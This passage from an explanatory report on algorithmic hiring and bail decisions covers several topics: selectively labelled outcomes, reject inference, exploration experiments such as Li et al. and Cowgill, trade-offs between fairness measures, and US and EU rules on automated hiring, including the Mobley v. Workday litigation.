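Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, they decided at random whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history that comes with a recommendation. The judge could release the person without payment or require cash bail. In the terms used here, release is acceptance and unnecessary bail is a wrong rejection. (The paper calls unnecessary bail a false positive.)

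Seeing the recommendation led the judge to agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly reduce the judge's errors. Following the recommendation automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail. The judge alone did better than the recommendation alone if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios the data did not show which was better, and the recommendation alone was not shown to be better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

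The threshold depends on the outcome. In a longer version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), it is 1.63 for failing to appear in court and 0.35 for violent crime. Someone who considers a release followed by a violent crime up to 2.9 times (1/0.35) as bad as an unnecessary bail should therefore still prefer the judge.

This is evidence against the recommendation, but not necessarily against the score behind it. A fixed formula turns the scores into "release" or "bail", so it contains an assumption about how bad each kind of error is. If the formula is too strict, the same scores might do better with a different cut-off. Llama 3, an older language model the researchers also tested, was harsher than the judge too. Their prompt described both risks but not how bad each one was, so the cut-off was left to the model. The results come from one county and about 40% of the cases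 in the full trial.

The researchers could draw a conclusion about the recommendation alone because it was usually stricter than the judge's decision. When the recommendation was to set bail and the judge released the person anyway, they could see what happened next. The judge set bail against a recommendation to release in only 9% of the cases decided without seeing the recommendation.

For the same reason, a strict hiring model is easy to test. Suppose the model would have hired only 50 of the 70 people whom recruiters hired with the probability hidden, and nobody else. If 45 of the 50 are suitable, the model would have avoided five bad hires and lost 15 suitable people, so it does better than the recruiters if a bad hire costs more than three times as much as losing a suitable person. If the model would also have hired 30 people whom the recruiters turned away, the firm has no outcomes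 for those 30.

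## What if nobody learns how rejected applicants would have done?

A firm sees how people perform only if it hires them, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. Researchers call such records selectively labelled, because the outcome, or label, is known only for people whom someone chose to accept. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues explain that this makes a model hard to test because the people with known outcomes are not a random sample of the people it will be used to assess. Lenders have the same difficulty. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests of credit models on approved applicants systematically misstate how accurate the models are for everyone who applies.

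### An error that leaves no trace

Suppose the firm takes people on for a short paid trial. Accepting an unsuitable person carries a loss of 1 and rejecting a suitable one a loss of 2, so the cut-off is 1/3. Every year the firm accepts the top two of the five bands and rejects the rest. But the model is wrong about the 0.20 band, where 40% of people are suitable.

| Probability | Accepted | Suitable, according to the model | Suitable in fact | Suitable, in the firm's records |
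|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 80 of 80 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 0.55 | 120 of 120 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 0.20 | 0 of 200 | 40 | 80 | no data |

The records match the model's predictions exactly, so a calibration check on them finds nothing wrong. Another ten years of the same policy would only add data about the top two bands. Rejecting the 0.20 band causes a loss of 80 × 2 = 160 a year, while accepting it would cause a loss of 120, so the firm loses an extra 40 a year that doesn't appear in its accounts.

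If the model instead gave 0.40 to a band in which only 20% were suitable, the firm would accept those people, see most of them fail and lower its estimate. Underestimates therefore tend to last longer than overestimates. They are most likely for people unlike those the firm has hired before, because the model has to extrapolate to estimate their probability.

### Restricted range and the wrong target

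Hiring data have two other common faults, which are easy to confuse with missing outcomes but need different repairs.

Restricted range makes a good model look weak. Suppose all five of the model's probabilities are right. Over all 1,000 applicants, the correlation between probability and suitability is 0.66. Among the 200 applicants in the top two bands, it is only 0.37, and the AUC falls from 0.88 to 0.70. The model was most useful for separating those 200 from the other 800, which a test on the 200 alone doesn't measure. A recruiter who is good at weeding out hopeless applications can look unskilled for the same reason. A firm that has scores for all its applicants can correct for this, as researchers do with validity figures.

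Selection can also hide a relationship completely. If a firm hires people with weak CVs only after outstanding interviews, its employees with weak CVs may do as well as the others. A model trained on the firm's employees would then wrongly give the CV no weight.

A separate problem is that a model can predict the wrong target, as when match scores predict who gets hired instead of who does well. Zhao and Wei add that clicks and applications on a job site depend on who saw an advert and who wanted the job, as well as who was qualified. Performance ratings can be wrong too. Suppose supervisors give a failing grade to one in five suitable people from a certain group. If 90% of the group's top applicants are suitable, only 72% will be recorded as suitable, which is below the cut-off of 0.833 for an offer. Hiring more of them wouldn't help, because the new ratings would contain the same error,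 so the firm needs a better measure of performance. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* discusses a similar case in criminal justice, where arrests are used to measure offences and the difference between the two isn't random.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders often estimate how rejected borrowers would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this practice, which is called reject inference. One version gives extra weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. For example, if recruiters interview one in ten applicants with a certain background, each interviewed applicant counts as ten.

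This works only if recruiters didn't choose that one person for a good reason missing from the data, such as an impressive covering letter. They must also have chosen somebody, and the firm in the example has nobody from the 0.20 band to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew.

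They propose using experts' agreement to fill some of the gaps, counting a case as a bad outcome if experts would consistently turn it down. This is sensible if the experts agree because they know something about how such cases turn out. But if recruiters all reject the 0.20 band because they follow the same mistaken estimate, filling the gaps this way makes the mistake permanent.

Researchers can sometimes track outcomes the firm doesn't normally see, including those of rejected applicants. Avery and colleagues followed job applicants and found that an AI assessment predicted their later employment success substantially better than human recruiters did. But success elsewhere depends partly on other employers' choices and may come in a different kind of job, so it can be the wrong outcome to predict.

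A firm that doesn't want to rely on any of these assumptions can calculate bounds. Suppose a recruiter accepts 20% of a band and 45% of those people prove suitable. They make up 9% of the band. The 80% she rejected could all be unsuitable or all be suitable, so between 9% and 89% of the band is suitable. If the firm assumes that the people she rejected are no more likely to be suitable than those she accepted, the upper limit falls to 45%. The range still includes the cut-off of 1/3, so the firm still can't tell whether to accept people in this band.

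A more lenient recruiter would narrow the range. If she sees similar applicants, accepts 80% of the band and finds half of those she accepts suitable, the share of suitable applicants in the band must be between 40% and 60%. The firm should then accept the whole band.

### Comparing strict and lenient recruiters

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency between human decision-makers to compare them with a model. Suppose a firm assigns applicants to two recruiters at random, 1,000 to each. It ranks the lenient recruiter's hires by the model's score, then removes the lowest-scoring from the list until as many remain as the strict recruiter hired.

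| | Hired | Suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Strict recruiter | 200 | 110 |
| Lenient recruiter | 300 | 150 |
| Lenient recruiter, without the model's lowest 100 | 200 | 130 |

The firm knows the outcome for everyone in the last row, because the lenient recruiter hired them all. Random assignment makes the two pools comparable, so the firm can conclude that using the model to be stricter gives 20 fewer bad hires than relying on the strict recruiter's judgement. The test covers the model only in combination with the lenient recruiter, so it can't show what would happen if the model accepted people she had turned down.

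In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this comparison to bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These figures also depend on estimated outcomes for defendants judges had jailed, so they are less certain than a comparison among released defendants.

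The same table also gives an estimate of how likely borderline applicants are to be suitable. The lenient recruiter hired 100 more people than the strict one and had 40 more hires who turned out to be suitable, which suggests that the extra people had a 0.40 probability of being suitable. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this approach by treating the decision-maker as an instrumental variable, something that affects who gets accepted but not how well they do.

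The figure of 0.40 is right only if the lenient recruiter would also have hired everyone the strict one hired, an assumption called monotonicity. Suppose instead that they look for different things. The lenient recruiter hires 160 people the strict one would reject, of whom 80 are suitable, and the strict recruiter hires 60 people the lenient one would reject, of whom 40 are suitable. The lenient recruiter still hires 100 more people overall and 40 more suitable people, but the suitable share is 50% in the first group and 67% in the second. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows how a weaker version of this assumption can fail when judges weigh evidence differently.

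### Accepting a few people in order to learn

If every recruiter rejects applicants in the 0.20 band, the firm can learn directly how they would do by accepting a few of them at random. This breaks the rule of minimising expected loss, which ignores how the result of one decision could improve later ones.

Suppose 0.20 is only the firm's best estimate. The true share is 0.40 with probability 1/3 and 0.10 with probability 2/3, which averages 0.20. The expected loss is 0.8 from accepting an applicant and 0.4 from rejecting one, so a firm that considers only this year rejects all 200.

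Now suppose another 200 such people will apply next year. The firm could accept ten at random this year, which adds 10 × 0.4 = 4 to its expected loss. If at least four of them do well, the firm's estimate for the band rises above 1/3, and it accepts everyone in the band next year.

If the true share is 0.40, at least four of the ten will do well 62% of the time, and accepting the band next year will then save 40. If the true share is 0.10, this happens only 1.3% of the time, but accepting the band will add 140 to the loss. The expected saving next year is

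1/3 × 0.62 × 40 − 2/3 × 0.013 × 140 ≈ 7

| Policy | Expected loss this year | Expected loss next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the band both years | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Accept ten at random, then decide | 84 | 73 | 157 |

Over several rounds, the firm should therefore reduce the loss it assigns to accepting someone by the value of what it expects to learn. Here that value averages 0.7 for each of the ten people, which is more than the extra loss of 0.4. The total gain is small because the firm uses the result only once. Using the result for ten years would save about 70. If fewer than about 114 such people were going to apply next year, and nobody after that, the experiment would lose more than it saved.

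Random acceptance needs fewer assumptions than the other methods, but the choice has to be random. If a recruiter picks the ten most promising people instead, the employer still won't learn how the other rejected applicants would have done.

### Favouring unfamiliar applicants

An exploration bonus helps the firm learn about the kinds of applicants it knows least about. The algorithm adds the bonus to each applicant's estimated probability of being suitable, and the bonus is larger when the estimate is less certain. In a simple version, it is 1.96 standard errors. If 20% of ten similar past hires were suitable, the applicant's score is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45, which is above the cut-off of 1/3. If 20% of 200 similar hires were suitable, the score is only 0.26, which is below the cut-off. The bonus shrinks as the firm sees more outcomes, so a group that does badly soon loses its advantage.

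Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested such an algorithm on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about 10% of those it interviewed. The researchers trained one algorithm to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. A second algorithm started from the same predictions and added

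1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

where x lists the applicant's characteristics, x̄ is their average and V measures how much those characteristics vary in the training data. Applicants with unusual characteristics get a larger bonus, especially if the training data contain few people like them. Both algorithms then chose as many people as the recruiters had from the applications of 2018 and early 2019, and updated their predictions after every 100 applicants.

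| Chosen by | Estimated share hired, if interviewed | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm without a bonus | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with a bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

The company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose, so the researchers estimated the algorithms' shares by reweighting the outcomes of similar people whom recruiters had interviewed. This assumes that recruiters didn't act on useful information missing from the data, which is plausible here because they saw only what applicants had entered in an online form.

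The researchers also checked whether restricted range made the recruiters look worse than they were. Among interviewed applicants, the recruiters' preferences didn't predict who got hired, but that could have been because the recruiters had already screened out the weakest applicants. If so, applicants picked by strict recruiters should have done better than those picked by lenient ones. Applicants were assigned to recruiters at random, and those picked by strict recruiters did no better.

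A third test looked at applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter happened to be lenient. Those with above-average scores were hired 8.5% of the time under either algorithm, compared with 6.3% of those with low scores under the algorithm with the bonus and 5.6% under the one without it. The standard errors are large enough that chance could explain both differences. Both differences favor the algorithms, but the evidence is much weaker than the jump from 10% to about 30% makes it seem.

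The study provides little evidence on whether exploration improves later decisions through learning. Li and colleagues replayed old records, so an algorithm could learn only from people whom recruiters had also interviewed. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, it got five outcomes. The researchers found no sign of either algorithm learning over the 16 months. In a simulation where one group's hiring rate rose steadily to 100%, the algorithm with the bonus shifted to that group sooner.

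Another weakness is that the algorithms predicted only who would be hired, not how well they would perform. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among those 296, the people recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to get a top rating. This doesn't support the idea that recruiters were passing over applicants who were likely to be hired in order to find better workers, but the sample is small and highly selected.

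### Tossing a coin for interviews

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reports an experiment in which a large company interviewed applicants whom recruiters would have rejected. The company trained an algorithm on past applications for software engineering jobs, then used it to score about 40,000 new ones. Around 800 applicants had an estimated probability of at least 10% of getting an offer. The company randomly selected half of them for an automatic interview and left the rest to recruiters as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

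Recruiters chose about half of these applicants for interview on their own. The automatic interviews added another 30% of applicants, whom recruiters would have turned down. With about 400 people in each group, that is roughly 120 extra interviews. Of those 120 people, 37% passed and got an offer. At the CV screen's cost ratio of 1/9, rejecting someone with a 0.37 probability of getting an offer has an expected loss of 3.33, compared with 0.63 for interviewing her, so these rejections were serious mistakes.

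The extra people did better in interviews than those whom both the algorithm and the recruiters had chosen. Once hired, they also produced more code, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The size of these advantages is uncertain because the unfinished draft leaves some comparisons blank. The coin toss covered only people the algorithm had chosen, so it revealed mistaken rejections by the recruiters but not by the algorithm.

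The result is surprising because the training data counted everyone who never got an interview as a failure. Cowgill attributes it to recruiters' inconsistency. Suppose 60% of one type of applicant and 30% of another would pass an interview, but recruiters prefer the weaker type. If they pick the stronger type 20% of the time, the success rates in the training data are 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% for the stronger type and 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% for the weaker, so the algorithm always picks the weaker. If they pick the stronger type 40% of the time, the rates are 24% and 18%, and the algorithm always picks the stronger.

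The recruiters' inconsistency therefore worked as an unplanned experiment. An algorithm that takes over the decisions removes that inconsistency, so a firm that retrains the algorithm on its own choices may have to deliberately accept some applicants the algorithm would reject, to learn how they do.

### Who bears the cost of exploration?

An experiment can harm the people in it. By the firm's own estimate, eight of the ten people it accepts from the 0.20 band will fail, and some of them may have left another job. The results will help later applicants rather than these ten. Using people this way without telling them is hard to justify, but a short paid trial on clear terms is much easier to defend than a permanent job that the firm expects to end badly. Rejecting the whole band can also do harm, because it may exclude 80 suitable people a year based on an estimate that nobody has checked.

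Accepting someone to learn how they do may also take a place from someone else. In Cowgill's experiment, the coin toss took no interviews away from anyone because the company added more. But when a firm has a fixed number of places, each person it accepts to learn from displaces someone with a better estimated chance of doing well.

The loss to the firm depends on the decision. With the losses for a job offer, hiring someone from the 0.20 band has an expected loss of 4, compared with 0.2 for rejecting that person. Even if the firm discovered that the true share was 0.40, it still wouldn't hire these people, so it would have taken on a higher expected loss for information it couldn't use. A firm that fills one post every few years also has little chance to use what it learns.

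Exploration has a much lower expected loss at the CV screen. Interviewing ten people from the 0.05 band adds an expected loss of only 5 wasted interviews, and the firm may find that it has underrated them. But the interviews would show only how well they interview, so the firm has to let some of them do the job to find out how well they would do it.

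## What do fairness aims and the law change?

The cut-off formula does not depend on an applicant's group. If each type of error causes the same loss for everyone and the scores are calibrated within each group, a single cut-off gives the lowest expected loss. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved this for bail in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. Detaining a defendant prevents a violent crime with probability p and causes a loss of c, measured in crimes prevented, so each detention has an average net benefit of p − c. The total benefit is highest when the judge detains everyone whose p is at least c and releases everyone else.

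The argument also applies to job offers. Hiring an applicant instead of rejecting her reduces the expected loss by 6 × (p − 0.833), whatever her group. Moving the cut-off away from 0.833 for one group therefore increases the expected loss, either by hiring applicants whose p is below 0.833 or by rejecting applicants whose p is above it.

### One cut-off, unequal results

Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the five-band example come from two groups of 500, and the model's probabilities are right in both.

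| Probability | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.55 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.20 | 110 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 140 |
| 0.03 | 200 | 200 |
| **Suitable** | **120 (24%)** | **80 (16%)** |

The firm applies the same cut-offs to both groups, 0.10 for an interview and 0.833 for an offer. The results still differ.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 48% | 32% |
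| Suitable people not interviewed | 7.5% | 16.3% |
| Unsuitable people interviewed | 33.9% | 22.1% |
| Offered a job | 10% | 6% |
| Suitable people not offered a job | 62.5% | 66.3% |
| Unsuitable people offered a job | 1.3% | 0.7% |

A cut-off determines the least promising person the firm will accept, while these rates depend on how many people fall above and below the cut-off. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Equal base rates wouldn't remove it, because one group's probabilities could still be more spread out than the other's.

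Corbett-Davies and colleagues found large gaps of this kind in records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. A single cut-off that detained 30% of them would detain 40% of the Black defendants and 18% of the white ones. Among defendants who didn't go on to be arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of the Black defendants and 14% of the white ones.

A calibrated score and a single cut-off can also hide deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a decision-maker who deliberately ignores useful information about one group. An employer could do this by giving everyone in the second group a probability of 0.16. The score would be calibrated, since 16% of the group are suitable, but nobody in it would get an offer, including the 30 people in the top band. The employer therefore has to use the evidence about both groups equally well.

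### Why the measures of fairness conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants, was biased against Black people. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that Black and white defendants with that label reoffended at similar rates.

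Both findings can be true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects the two measures with a formula. In hiring terms, with π for the base rate and v for the share of accepted people who are suitable, it reads:

share of unsuitable people accepted = π/(1−π) × (1−v)/v × share of suitable people accepted

In the job offer example, v is 0.90 in both groups. In the first group, the firm hires 0.24/0.76 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.375, or 1.3%, of the unsuitable people. If it also hired 37.5% of the suitable people in the second group, it would hire 0.8% of the unsuitable people there. The two groups can match on v and on both error rates only if their base rates are equal or the firm accepts no unsuitable people. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable wherever the label was equally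 reliable for both groups.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. Its three fairness conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for suitable people in both groups, and the same average score for unsuitable people in both groups.

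A short calculation shows the difficulty. Calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of suitable people in it. If suitable people score x on average and unsuitable people score y, then πx + (1−π)y = π, which rearranges to

y / (1−x) = π / (1−π)

Two groups with the same average scores for suitable people (x) and unsuitable people (y) must therefore have the same base rate, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). In the example, suitable people average 0.58 in the first group and 0.51 in the second, while unsuitable people average 0.13 and 0.09. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all three conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, and that the result applies to human judgements as well as algorithms.

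Even perfect prediction wouldn't make selection rates equal. A firm that hired exactly the suitable people would hire 24% of the first group and 16% of the second.

### The four-fifths guideline

US federal agencies adopted a rough test for unequal selection rates in 1978. Under their guideline, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This threshold isn't a legal limit. Smaller gaps can count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps may not count if they are based on small numbers.

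In the example, the firm makes offers to 10% of the first group and 6% of the second, so the ratio is 0.6. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 2% of the time.

The firm could reach a ratio of 0.8 by hiring ten more people from the second group's 0.55 band. Each has an expected loss of 2.25 if hired and 0.55 if rejected, so the total expected loss rises by 17. The firm could instead reject 13 people from the first group's top band, leaving 37 hires from the first group and 30 from the second, a ratio of 0.81. Each rejection adds 0.4 to the expected loss, or 5.2 in all. The second method adds less loss, but nobody else in the second group gets a job, and about 12 of the 13 people rejected are suitable.

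If the firm treats the guideline as a constraint, it can calculate a shadow price, as it did for interview slots. One more hire from the second group allows 1.25 more from the first, which is worth 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. Adding this 0.5 to the benefit of hiring someone from the second group lowers that group's cut-off from 0.833 to 0.75. Each hire from the first group uses up four-fifths of what a hire from the second allows, so subtracting 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from the benefit of hiring someone from the first group raises that group's cut-off to 0.90.

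Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule under each of three fairness requirements sets a separate cut-off for each group. They also estimate how much worse outcomes would be under these rules in Broward County if judges still detained 30% of defendants.

| Requirement | Detainees a single cut-off would release | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
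| Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The study counts an arrest as a crime. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the table's estimates of the losses caused by the requirements are too high.

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Turning away 13 people because of their race would also be unlawful. Discarding the results because of their racial pattern is risky too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam for that reason.

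The firm therefore has to use other predictors and procedures, preferably chosen before it sees anyone's score. Structured interviews, for example, usually show smaller racial differences than cognitive ability tests, and by the revised estimates they also predict performance better. Better recruitment can also help. If 11 more people from the second group applied and all were in the top band, the firm would hire 41 of that group's 511 applicants, and the ratio would reach 0.8. Attracting more applicants with the same mix of scores would increase the number hired but leave the ratio at 0.6.

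More accurate evidence doesn't always narrow the gap. If a perfect reviewer examined everyone in the top two bands, the firm would hire 89 people from the first group and 49 from the second. The ratio would fall to 0.55, even though the firm would make far fewer mistakes.

### A constraint, a term in the loss, or neither

Defenders of a single cut-off argue that it holds everyone to the same standard. Two applicants with the same probability get the same decision, and nobody loses a job because of her group. On this view, unequal error rates reflect differences between the applicant pools and aren't evidence that the firm is harsher on one group.

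The argument for a single cut-off is strong when the probabilities are right, but it is little help to suitable applicants in the second group, who are more than twice as likely as those in the first to be denied an interview, through no fault of their own. The argument is weaker still if the model learned from ratings that understate how well one group performs. A single cut-off also minimises only the losses in the firm's own matrix, and whether the matrix should include applicants' losses is a separate dispute.

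People who want the firm to depart from the single cut-off can ask for a constraint or for an extra term in the loss. A constraint guarantees a result, such as a ratio of 0.8, but the loss it adds depends on the applicant pool. In the example, the added loss is 0.5 per additional hire from the second group, or 1.7 if the firm still hires everyone it would otherwise have hired. An extra term instead sets a fixed penalty for each missing hire, so the ratio can vary. With a penalty of 0.4, the firm would leave the ratio at 0.6.

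The form of the term matters as well as its size. The firm can reduce a term that penalises the gap between the groups by hiring fewer people from the first group, but doing so won't reduce a term that counts only the worse-off group's losses.

Fairness seems more useful as a term in the loss than as a constraint, because a firm that adopts a constraint also accepts a higher loss for the sake of fairness and ought to know how much higher. In the United States, a firm can't use the value it places on fairness to justify separate cut-offs by race, but it can use that value to help choose a procedure for everyone. Suppose one model has a loss of 168 and a ratio of 0.6, and another has a loss of 172 and a ratio of 0.82. The firm should choose the second model if it values the narrower gap at more than the additional loss of 4.

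### When a fairer policy costs less later

All these comparisons treat applicants as fixed, but a loan or a job can change how someone does next time. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy eventually also lowers the decision-maker's loss. In their model, a lender sets a cut-off for each group by minimising a weighted sum of its own loss and a measure of unfairness. Borrowers' credit scores then rise if they repay and fall if they default, and the lender applies the same cut-offs to the changed population.

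Suppose a default costs 5 and a repaid loan earns 1, so the cut-off is again 0.833. Lending to someone with a 0.80 probability of repaying has an expected loss of 0.2. If she repays, her probability rises to 0.90, and a second loan earns 0.4 on average. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time, as it would have done anyway. The expected later gain is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which is more than the expected loss of 0.2 on the first loan.

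Valdrighi and colleagues prove that ignoring fairness can be a mistake because of a similar effect. Their result holds when unfairness means the loss of the worse-off group, and accepting people from that group at the cut-off makes them, on average, less costly to the lender afterwards than rejecting them would. Some policy that gives fairness more weight is then at least as good for both sides in the second round, and better for one of them. If unfairness means the gap between the groups, the lender must also gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the other, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other.

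A simulation of 500,000 borrowers used US credit data on white and Black consumers, with the same costs of 5 and 1. When a repayment raised a score by half as much as a default lowered it, every fairness weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice. At that weight, the cut-off score fell from about 655 to 580 for Black applicants and stayed the same for white applicants. Penalising the gap instead led the lender to refuse more white applicants, who made up 88% of the population, and the lender's second-round loss was lowest when it ignored fairness.

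This is weaker support for separate cut-offs than it first appears. In the simulation, the lender would also gain by slightly lowering the cut-off for white applicants, so part of the benefit comes from being more lenient, which could apply to everyone. The comparison covers only the second round and omits the cost of the first. An employer would also gain less than a lender, because people it hires don't usually apply again, and another firm may benefit from their experience.

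The simulation also showed a problem with counting wrong rejections as losses, as the five-band example does. In an extreme case where scores could only fall, lending to more Black applicants made them less creditworthy on average. The lender's measured loss still fell, because rejecting people whose scores had dropped sharply no longer counted as wrong. A firm that tracks its regret over time should therefore check whether any decrease comes from applicants being worse off.

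### European law and the automated score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The regulation's preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example. This right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract or a specific law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

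If code rejects a case because a probability is below the cut-off, and nobody looks at the case, the rejection is clearly an automated decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave banks a probability that a customer would repay, and a bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score. The court held that producing the probability is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about the contract.

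By the same reasoning, a recruitment-software company could be making the decision when it supplies a score, even if the employer chooses the cut-off. Having the model estimate and the firm decide is good practice for controlling costs, but it doesn't take the score outside Article 22. European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than token and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A recruiter who approves every recommendation wouldn't meet that standard. A firm that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 therefore can't ban overrides, even though managers who more often overruled a job test hired people who left sooner.

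The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, as Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*. The Act's duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers will have to examine their training data for bias, state how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using the system and assign competent people to oversee it. These people must be able to disregard or reverse its output.

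The Act does not set a cut-off or a permitted ratio between groups. The developer's accuracy figure does not replace the employer's own calibration check.

### Federal law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, covers two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that screens out one group much more than another. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, so a probability that the employer has checked against job performance is much easier to defend than a match score of unknown meaning. The employer can still lose if it refused an alternative that would have served its purpose with less disparate impact.

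The federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on assessing the adverse impact of hiring software. In a June 2026 memo, the federal government argued that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. Employers now face less risk from federal agencies, but they can still lose to private plaintiffs because neither an order nor a memo can repeal a statute.

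*Mobley v. Workday* is the most prominent private case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), the judge has allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed but rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate.

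The case could make a company liable for the effects of the scores it produces. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court found it plausible that employers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which would make Workday their agent. In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports her reasoning that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. Workday told HR Dive that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control.

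More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and the court has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

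Outsiders may find that hard to establish. In May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, the plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's scores of job applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that also covers background checks. If they are right, employers would need an applicant's permission to obtain such a report and would have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She could then dispute any errors. Employers could keep their cut-offs, but could no longer apply them to scores that applicants knew nothing about.

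### State and city rules

States and cities have added their own rules. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls Connecticut's provision on employers' liability the strictest of any state's.

| Rule | Applies from | Main requirement | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit, public results and notice to candidates | Exposes differences in scores or selection rates |
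| California civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Discrimination law covers automated systems, and employers keep records for four years | Preserves evidence about scores and cut-offs |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | January 2026 | No AI that has a discriminatory effect, no postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups, and notice of AI use | Limits what goes into the score |
| Connecticut law on AI in employment | October 2026 | Employers can't use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim | Keeps responsibility with the employer |
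| California privacy regulations | January 2027 | Notice and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out when a tool replaces or largely replaces human judgement | Gives firms a reason to keep people involved |

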